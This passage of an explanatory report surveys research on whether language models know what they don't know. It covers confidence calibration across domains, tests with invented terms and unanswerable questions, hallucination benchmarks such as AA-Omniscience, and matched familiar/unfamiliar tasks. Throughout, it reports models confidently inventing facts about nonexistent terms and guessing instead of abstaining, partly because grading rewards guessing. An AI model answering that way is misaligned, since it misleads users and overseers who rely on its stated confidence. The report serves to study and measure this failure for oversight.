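The first version of the Atlas contained a serious processing error. The program that read the models' replies inserted a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one, which happened in 980 of the 1,500 replies from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. The first version treated these values as the model's own confidence and described an unusual failure, with an AUROC of 0.530. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC is 0.800. Counting the replies that contain no number would help an overseer who collects stated confidence avoid the same mistake.

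The way a model expresses confidence matters too. Cacioli had results for 20 of the models from a second test, in which the model chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. A model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones through these choices did not correlate with its AUROC in the Atlas. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers on the second test, but its stated confidence on MMLU had a respectable AUROC of 0.769. The two tests also used different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

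### Better monitoring or fewer errors

A new model can have a higher AUROC than its predecessor because it is better at recognizing its own mistakes, or because it no longer makes some of the confident errors that lowered the older model's score. To separate these explanations, Cacioli took the questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70, then measured how many of them the newer model got right and whether its confidence was lower on those it still got wrong.

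| Older and newer model | Overall AUROC | Confident errors by the older model | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.565, 0.771 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.708, 0.798 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.798, 0.792 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.734, 0.769 | 135 | 47% | −1.8 points |

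Gemma improved mainly by making fewer errors. Gemma 4 missed 32 questions that its predecessor had got right, and its average confidence on them was 91, so these new mistakes would have passed most thresholds. Opus 4.5 fixed a smaller share of its predecessor's errors but was clearly less confident about the ones it repeated.

Confidence would probably fall somewhat by chance alone, because the test picks questions on which the older model happened to be very confident. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the fall for Opus 4.5, since the same selection produced almost no fall between Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Opus 4.5 was also about 8 points less confident on the old errors it corrected, so it may have become more cautious about questions its predecessor found hard, rather than better at detecting its own wrong answers.

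### Searching for miscalibrated regions without subject labels

If subject labels group questions poorly, an alternative is to let the model's errors define the groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for kinds of questions on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident, without naming any subjects in advance. They define a miscalibration field, which gives the expected difference between outcome and confidence for each question x:

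$$\delta(x) = E[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

Here Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f is the model's confidence. A negative value means overconfidence, so the sign is opposite to that of the overconfidence measure C minus A.

One answer reveals very little about this field, because a question with a 70% chance of a right answer still produces only a 1 or a 0. The method therefore averages over similar questions. A small neural network, φ, turns each question into a point in space, and the estimate for a new question is a weighted average over the graded ones:

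$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_i\,(y_i - f_i)}{\sum_i K_i}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weight K is close to 1 for nearby questions and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. Suppose a question has three graded neighbors, far too few in practice, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The model got the first wrong with 80% confidence, the second right with 70% and the third wrong with 60%. Outcome minus confidence is −0.8, 0.3 and −0.6, and the weighted average is −0.475, which suggests the model is overconfident by about 48 percentage points.

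The result depends on which questions the network places close together. If it groups overconfident regions with underconfident ones, their errors cancel and the estimates are near zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train the network to make the squared estimates as large as possible. On its own, this would lead the network to isolate every question, and luck on a single answer would look like a pattern. They prevent this with a penalty for having too few neighbors, and use separate test questions to check whether the regions are real. In an artificial dataset with three known regions whose errors cancelled overall, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true field.

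They then applied the method to 12 models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families on four benchmarks. Three were MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The fourth, HH-RLHF, tests whether a model can identify which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse of the two regions the method found (one overconfident, one underconfident) exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. In those 18 cases, the worse region contained 41% of the test questions on average.

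The regions didn't always match existing labels. HH-RLHF divides its questions into "helpful" and "harmless", but for Qwen3-8B this division missed much of the opposing over- and underconfidence that the method found. In several model families, the field varied more in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that abilities may improve unevenly as models grow, leaving confidence well matched to accuracy in some areas but not others.

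The estimates can also help correct confidence. Standard corrections, which adjust all answers with the same confidence in the same way, improved calibration overall but often worsened it on questions where it had been good. Correcting confidence according to each question's region reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening calibration where it was already good.

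For an overseer, the main limitation is that the method needs graded answers to questions similar to the new one, so graded law answers alone wouldn't be enough for a chemistry question. All 12 models were also base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because that training can harm calibration, so the results may not carry over to the models companies normally use.

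### Training confidence on one kind of task

Training a model to state calibrated confidence in a domain with plenty of graded answers does not always make its confidence reliable elsewhere. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Universal*, tested how well such training carries over to other tasks and found that the tasks fell into two families. Training on one reasoning task often improved calibration on other reasoning tasks, and sometimes accuracy as well. Training also transferred among tasks that involve retrieving or copying information. But training on one family made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other.

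Jang and colleagues attribute this to confidence having a different meaning in each family. The doubt is about whether the steps are correct in a reasoning task, and about whether the model has found the right piece of evidence in a retrieval task. When they trained models to treat these as two separate quantities, transfer between the families returned.

This suggests that the kind of work a question requires may matter more than its subject. Finding a clause in a contract may have more in common with finding a boiling point in a chemistry handbook than with working out how two clauses interact. If so, a company with graded answers in law should sort them by kind of task before using them to draw conclusions about the model's answers in chemistry.

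### Other benchmarks and newer models

Cacioli calls a test on a separate benchmark, such as GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), the necessary next step for the Atlas. The closest existing replication, Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on open-ended trivia questions, using token-based confidence. It measured how much knowing a model's confidence reduced the uncertainty about whether its answer was right. For all four models, the reduction was smallest in science and technology. For Gemma 2, it was 8% there and 28% in popular culture.

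This result held after a major correction to the grading, but an earlier claim that the less accurate models had more informative confidence did not. The grading program had marked 53% of one model's right answers as wrong, often because the model wrote a full sentence instead of a short phrase. The science result now has some support from a different test format, but only in small models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, still describes the evidence for differences between domains as early.

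Studies of calibration rank the subjects differently. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini was about equally well calibrated in most MMLU-Pro subjects, but notably worse in law and engineering. The Atlas found the best discrimination in the applied group, which includes law. These findings are compatible, since poor calibration doesn't rule out good discrimination.

Mathematics shows the opposite combination. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), nearly all of the 15 models tested had high accuracy and well-calibrated confidence in mathematics, but in the Atlas, formal reasoning had the lowest average discrimination. As with model Z in the first section, confidence can be well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong.

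Difficulty can change calibration even when the subject and type of question stay the same, as Michael and colleagues showed. They gave models a person's sex and a minimum age, asked for a guess at the age of death, and then asked how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. The true chance of success fell from 92% on the easiest version to 10% on the hardest, but average confidence fell only from 81% to 34%.

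Factual questions show a similar pattern. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested nine models. One of them, GPT-4o, answered 90% of TriviaQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.07. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of short factual questions, it answered 35% correctly, with a calibration error of 0.45. Both sets test general knowledge, so a report that grouped questions only by subject might have combined them. *BAS* (2026) also reports that leading models had almost no calibration error on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, but were severely overconfident on harder tasks.

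In Chhikara's experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA rose to 73% and its calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.04 when it could choose from four options instead of writing its own answer. Part of the improvement came from the questions becoming easier. But the Atlas and most of the calibration results of Kadavath and colleagues come from multiple-choice tests, whereas a company's lawyers and chemists usually ask open questions. Good calibration on MMLU may therefore be a poor guide to a model's calibration at work.

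Newer models are still overconfident on hard tests. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both newer than those in the Atlas. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that combines text with images, all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident by 10 points, and the worst model by 60. These figures combine all subjects, whereas AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, reports results by domain.

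Choi and colleagues also showed that badly calibrated confidence can make grading more efficient. They sorted GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions by confidence and drew a random sample from each level, in proportion to its size. With 200 graded answers, their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. Taking equal numbers from each level raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because many of the graded answers then came from levels that contained few answers. A company that has hired a chemist could use the proportional method to measure accuracy in chemistry.

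Confidence can carry some information even at the limits of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model tried to settle the other 87. Its probabilities predicted which ones it would settle with an AUROC of 0.714. The test was demanding because the model had already excluded problems it expected to fail on, which might have been the easiest to rank. But all the conjectures came from one field, so the result doesn't show whether the model could rank problems equally well in another.

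## Tests with questions the model does not or cannot know

Grading a model's chemistry answers normally takes a chemist. But if the company asks its model about a reaction that an employee made up, anyone can grade the answer, because every description of the reaction is wrong. The model should reply that it doesn't recognize the reaction. Researchers use questions like this to measure how often a model answers when it should abstain.

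The questions can be about invented people, terms or events; real events after the model's training data ends; private facts; or material that the developer removed from the training data. The tester counts how many of these questions the model answers. The answers need to be hard to guess. A model whose data ends in June can usually name a country's prime minister in July, because the prime minister rarely changes from one month to the next. A company testing a model on private facts could ask for the exact date it signed a certain lease, but not whether the lease has a termination clause, because many leases do.

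A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on a test made up only of questions it can't answer, even if it couldn't tell what it doesn't know. A good test therefore also includes questions that the model should be able to answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested whether 20 models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, could identify unanswerable questions. The models had some ability to do so, but people were considerably better.

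### Over-claiming questionnaires

Psychologists use invented items to identify people who exaggerate their knowledge. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) trace the idea to a 1972 consumer survey in which every item was fictitious. Their questionnaire mixes 120 real items with 30 invented ones across ten categories, such as physical sciences and fine arts. Respondents rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

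Mixing the two kinds of item allows separate scores for knowledge and exaggeration. Let H be the share of real items that a person claims to know, and F the share of invented items. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Suppose one person claims to know 90% of the real items and 50% of the invented ones, while another claims to know 60% and 15%. Both have an accuracy of 1.3, so they are equally good at telling real items from invented ones. But the first has a bias of 0.64 and the second −0.39, because the first claims to know more items of both kinds. The same formulas work for a model if answering a question counts as claiming to know an item.

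In a preliminary study of 44 students, the accuracy score correlated 0.48 with an IQ test, and the bias score correlated 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Students who over-claimed in one category tended to do so in the others. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject, such as biology, over-claimed in that subject in particular. Warning participants that some items were invented made them more cautious, but The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the self-described experts still over-claimed more than other people.

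If models followed the same pattern, they might invent facts most readily in their strong domains, where an overseer is least likely to look for them.

The questionnaire itself has rarely been used on language models. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave it to GPT-3.5 twice. The model got a perfect score both times, so Speed dropped the questionnaire as a measure of the tendency to give false information. The model may have scored perfectly because the questionnaire asks only whether an item is familiar. Chatbot users usually ask for an explanation of something, which assumes that it exists.

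### Invented terms and names

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how much this difference in wording matters. They created 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. Examples include the medical term "hemophilia lymphoma", the legal term "reversion nullius" and the "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models about the rest. Another model judged whether each reply was an abstention.

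Six small open models took the full test. They failed to abstain 16% of the time when asked whether something existed and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. When asked where the Delta Air train crash happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York. The next table shows how often some of the 23 models failed to abstain on a sample of invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
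|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash was usually right when asked directly whether a term existed, yet it gave meanings for 42% of the nonexistent terms. The company could therefore take the easy precaution of asking, in a separate conversation, whether a reaction or legal doctrine exists before asking about it.

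Larger models were not always better. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, while Llama 3.1 8B explained 26%. Extra training in a subject had mixed effects. A version of Mistral 7B specialized in law failed to abstain on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general version. A biomedical version failed to abstain on 76% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 67% for the general version. These results resemble those for self-described experts, but Google's MedGemma 4B failed to abstain much less often than the general Gemma 3 4B (47% against 90%).

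Jung and Gonen also asked about common real terms and names. The models that abstained most often on invented items tended to abstain more on these too. Some of their advantage may therefore come from lower bias, in the sense used by Paulhus and colleagues, rather than a better ability to recognize what is real.

An overseer is more likely to ask about obscure real things than about invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, type of question and dataset, models' abstention rates on invented items correlated at 0.78 with their rates on rare real items, but only at 0.31 with their rates on common ones. The company could therefore use made-up reactions to compare how readily different models answer questions about obscure chemistry. The test doesn't measure whether their answers about real reactions are correct, so it can't show which answers to accept.

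A reply in which the model abstains can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found false information about a related subject in 11.

### AA-Omniscience

Invented items leave out the more common case, in which a question has an answer but the model doesn't know it. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, covers this case with difficult factual questions. The original set contained 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the developers used leading models' results to make sure the set was hard enough. The models had no access to search, and the developers instructed them that admitting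 ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

A grading model sorts the replies into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. The two main scores are

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. On a test with only invented items, where no answer can be right, it is the share of questions the model answers.

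At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The accuracy and hallucination rates in the table come from the paper and the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

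| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but when it answered, it was wrong more often than right. It abstained often, but it knew much less than the other models. An overseer deciding whether to accept an answer needs the last column, which is the selective risk with partially correct answers left out.

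Different models led in different domains. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A company could use these rankings to choose one model for law and another for chemistry.

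The rankings are less useful for measuring one model's accuracy gap. The published chart scales scores within each domain, so it can be used to compare models with each other but not to compare one model's law score with its science score. Even the unscaled scores would partly reflect how strictly the developers filtered the questions in each domain. The current version also averages only about 71 questions per topic, so an accuracy of 79% on a typical topic would be uncertain by more than 9 points either way.

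That version, 1.1, dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. It answered the other 9% partially correctly or not at all. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which here is 12 divided by 21, or about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding).

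Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. Google's models had done very badly a year earlier. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported 91% for that model on the original questions. The new questions are unlikely to explain such a large drop, so developers can evidently make a model much more willing to abstain.

A high hallucination rate can be misleading for a model that knows a lot. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, the rate doubles to 50%, although the number of wrong answers hasn't changed. Part of the difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models may come from this effect.

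Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The two Gemini 4 models are not among the top three by net score, which implies that each got no more than about 66% of the questions right. Suppose one of them got 60% right. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it would have got only 1.6% of the questions wrong, for a net score of 58. Wrong answers would make up about 3% of its right and wrong answers combined, compared with 13% for Claude Fable 5.2. If each wrong answer subtracted two points instead of one, this model would score 57 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score 55.

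### Why training and grading reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces the habit of guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The paper compares writing true statements with an easier task, which is to sort an equal mix of true and false statements. If V is the number of true statements, E the number of false ones and s the error rate at sorting, then the share of the model's statements that are false is at least

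$$2s - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. To see why, use the model as a sorter that accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Each false statement that passes is one that the model writes fairly often. If true statements fail to pass, a calibrated model must write low-probability statements about as often as such true statements occur in its training text, and most of those it writes are false when E is much larger than V. Either way, errors in sorting become errors in writing.

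If a person's birthday is not in the training text and follows no pattern, no method can tell the true date from a false one better than chance, so s is 50%. With 364 false dates for one true date, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.7% for a perfectly calibrated model, which is also the error rate of random guessing. A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match the training text, and δ would be large.

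The same reasoning applies to facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of all birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, more than an abstention would. Developers who select models by such scores will favor those that guess. The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so by Chow's rule guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident.

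This explains why models guess, but it doesn't imply that they lack the information they would need to abstain.

### Internal signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for signs of whether the model could recall facts about a given name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many simpler signals. Some signals were active when the model could recall facts about the athlete, film, city or song named, and others when the name was unfamiliar. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" signal made the chat version of the model decline questions about famous people, and strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about people who didn't exist.

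Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of signals that leads the model to decline to answer is active by default, and a familiar name suppresses it. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. This could be one reason a model would invent facts in a strong domain, where most names are familiar.

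It might also help explain the later results of Jung and Gonen, whose invented terms consist largely of familiar parts. "Hemophilia" and "lymphoma" are both common words, so they might suppress a refusal even though the combination is new. This is a guess, because Jung and Gonen didn't examine the models' internal signals. An outside company usually can't examine them either, because developers of commercial models rarely give customers access to them.

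### Uncertainty about what a model should not know

All these tests assume that the tester knows what the model could have learned. Developers seldom publish their training data, so testers often have to estimate what it contains. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats well-known fictional characters as probably familiar to a model and newly made-up ones as probably unfamiliar. Even an invented term can turn out to be real. When Jung and Gonen searched the web for their supposedly nonexistent items, 4.6% appeared to exist.

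Removing material from the training data does not guarantee that a model lacks the related ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The model may have worked out attacks from its general knowledge of software, or some of the material may have escaped the filter. A tester who assumed that the model could know nothing about hacking would have mistaken most of its right answers for bluffing.

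Facts that vary by place and change over time create a different problem, because a model may have learned an answer that used to be right. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on the practical details of how to vote. NPR (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

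Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. A Claude model leads AA-Omniscience, which tests difficult but mostly stable facts. A high score there evidently doesn't guarantee good answers about local rules, although the two tests may have used different versions of Claude.

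The company could face the same problem in the model's strong domain. If contract law changes after the model's training data ends, the model may confidently give the old rule, and that answer would count as correct under an answer key the lawyers wrote before the change.

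## Tests that change a familiar task while keeping its difficulty

A model may be less accurate in chemistry than in contract law only because the chemistry questions are harder, and nobody can match questions from two subjects for difficulty. A matched pair reduces this problem by presenting the same task in a familiar and an unfamiliar form. Both forms require the same method, so lower accuracy on the unfamiliar one is more likely to come from its unfamiliarity.

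### Addition in two bases

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 47 in base 10, you add 5 and 7 to get twelve, write 2 and carry 1, then add 3, 4 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 82. In base 9 the steps are the same, but twelve is nine plus three, so you write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 83.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to work step by step through 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. To check that it understood each base, they also asked it which number follows a given one.

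| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no examples | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Addition, 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |
| Comprehension check | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

GPT-4 passed the base 9 check 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain most of the 60-point gap. Familiarity probably explains more of it. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and GPT-4 did better in them than in 9 and 11, even though the latter are closer to 10. Worked examples closed most of the gap, which suggests that GPT-4 had much of the ability but didn't apply it reliably.

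The changed task is not always exactly as hard as the original. For example, 27 + 62 needs no carrying in base 10, where the sum is 89, but two carries in base 9, where it is 100. Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

They built 11 tasks in all. The next table shows GPT-4's results on some of the others, again working step by step.

| Task | Familiar form | Altered form | Accuracy |
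|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a Python program's output | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 74% / 25% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 99% / 83% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal setup | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% / 54% |
| Place objects by compass direction | Normal map | Map rotated 180 degrees | 98% / 9% |

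GPT-4 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on the altered chess task, so it had almost no ability there. It kept most of its accuracy on the altered logic task, but a model could have solved that task by swapping the odd words back for ordinary ones.

### How common the answer is

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found accuracy gaps even when the task's rules stayed the same. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% when it wasn't. These pairs are better matched in difficulty than the two number bases, because shifting a letter or moving a word takes the same work whatever the message.

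McCoy and colleagues trace the effect to training. A model that has learned to predict the next word tends to favor likely text, even when a task has only one right answer, so its mistakes read well. When each letter of the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." was shifted by 12 places, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same message correctly with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common online. Someone who saw only the two answers would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

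Later cipher tests fit this account. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was equally accurate on the first, second and third letters only when the text was English words and the shift was 3, as in the classic Caesar cipher. This suggests that it had memorized that mapping.

Frequency doesn't explain every error, however. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested causal reasoning about policies and found that a study's citation count did not predict whether models answered correctly about it. Models were right only 39% of the time about a famous experiment in which daycares fined parents for collecting their children late. The paper attributes such errors to results that conflict with intuition.

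### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models define concepts with how well they apply them. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements.

Their argument begins with exams. People misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, so a short list of questions can rule out all of them. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F_h the set of interpretations that people hold. A set of questions S, which the paper calls a keystone, is a valid test for people if

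$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

If a model can hold an interpretation outside F_h, it may pass the exam and still misapply the concept in ways no person would.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when asked whether an example fitted the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues report this last result as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, which is double the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

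GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't.

The comparison has no human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. Defining a concept and applying it also differ in difficulty. A sentence or two can define a Shakespearean sonnet, but writing one takes fourteen lines in the right meter and rhyme. The result is therefore weaker evidence about pattern-matching than the cipher tests. It is still directly useful to the company with the contract law questions, because it suggests that a model's correct account of a legal doctrine is poor evidence that it will apply the doctrine correctly to a particular contract.

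The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. The paper's evidence on reasoning models is mixed. When models classified examples they had written, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. But when models graded answers to new questions they had written, o3-mini had a higher potemkin rate than GPT-4o.

### How far the gaps have closed

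Reasoning models almost completely closed some of the gaps from 2023. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. The gaps returned on harder versions of the tests. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

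Some of the early gaps were also exaggerated. GSM-Symbolic tests models on rewritten versions of 100 school mathematics problems. In the original results, Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 50% on the unmodified problems to 26% on the rewritten ones. When *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reran the test, accuracy was 48% on both. Across 15 open models, the median drop was 6.5 points in the original results and 3.4 in the rerun.

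*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that stronger models now largely handle changes to the format and wording of the same 100 problems. These models still tended to give an answer when a change made a problem impossible to solve.

Results are more mixed in competition mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME, an American contest, in 13 ways. All the models did fairly well on problems with replaced words, and most closed models also did well with the other changes. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average, about as much as two much smaller open models. Some of the changes distorted the syntax or encoded the text visually, which would slow down a human reader too.

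In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) tested models on a task closer to office work. They gave models tables from a football database and asked 214 questions twice, once with real facts in the tables and once with false ones, such as the wrong country for a club. The prompt told the models to use only the tables. GPT-5.4 Mini did equally well on both versions when it had to look up a single entry. Its accuracy was 10 points lower on the false facts when it had to combine tables, and 19 points lower when it also had to compare, count or order entries. On these hardest questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell only from 95% to 89%. The models' explanations often showed that they had used real-world knowledge instead of the tables. A model could make the same mistake with a contract that gives a common legal term an unusual definition.

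The largest gaps came from programming. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) posed 80 problems in Python and in five languages that hobbyists designed to be strange. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. The best models solved every problem in Python but no more than 11% in any of the strange languages. These languages are hard by design, so the two versions of the task are not close in difficulty.

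Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models edit files, run programs and fix their mistakes in four of the languages (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). The next table shows the results alongside scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real Python projects.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Four unfamiliar languages |
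|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 78% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77% | 11% |

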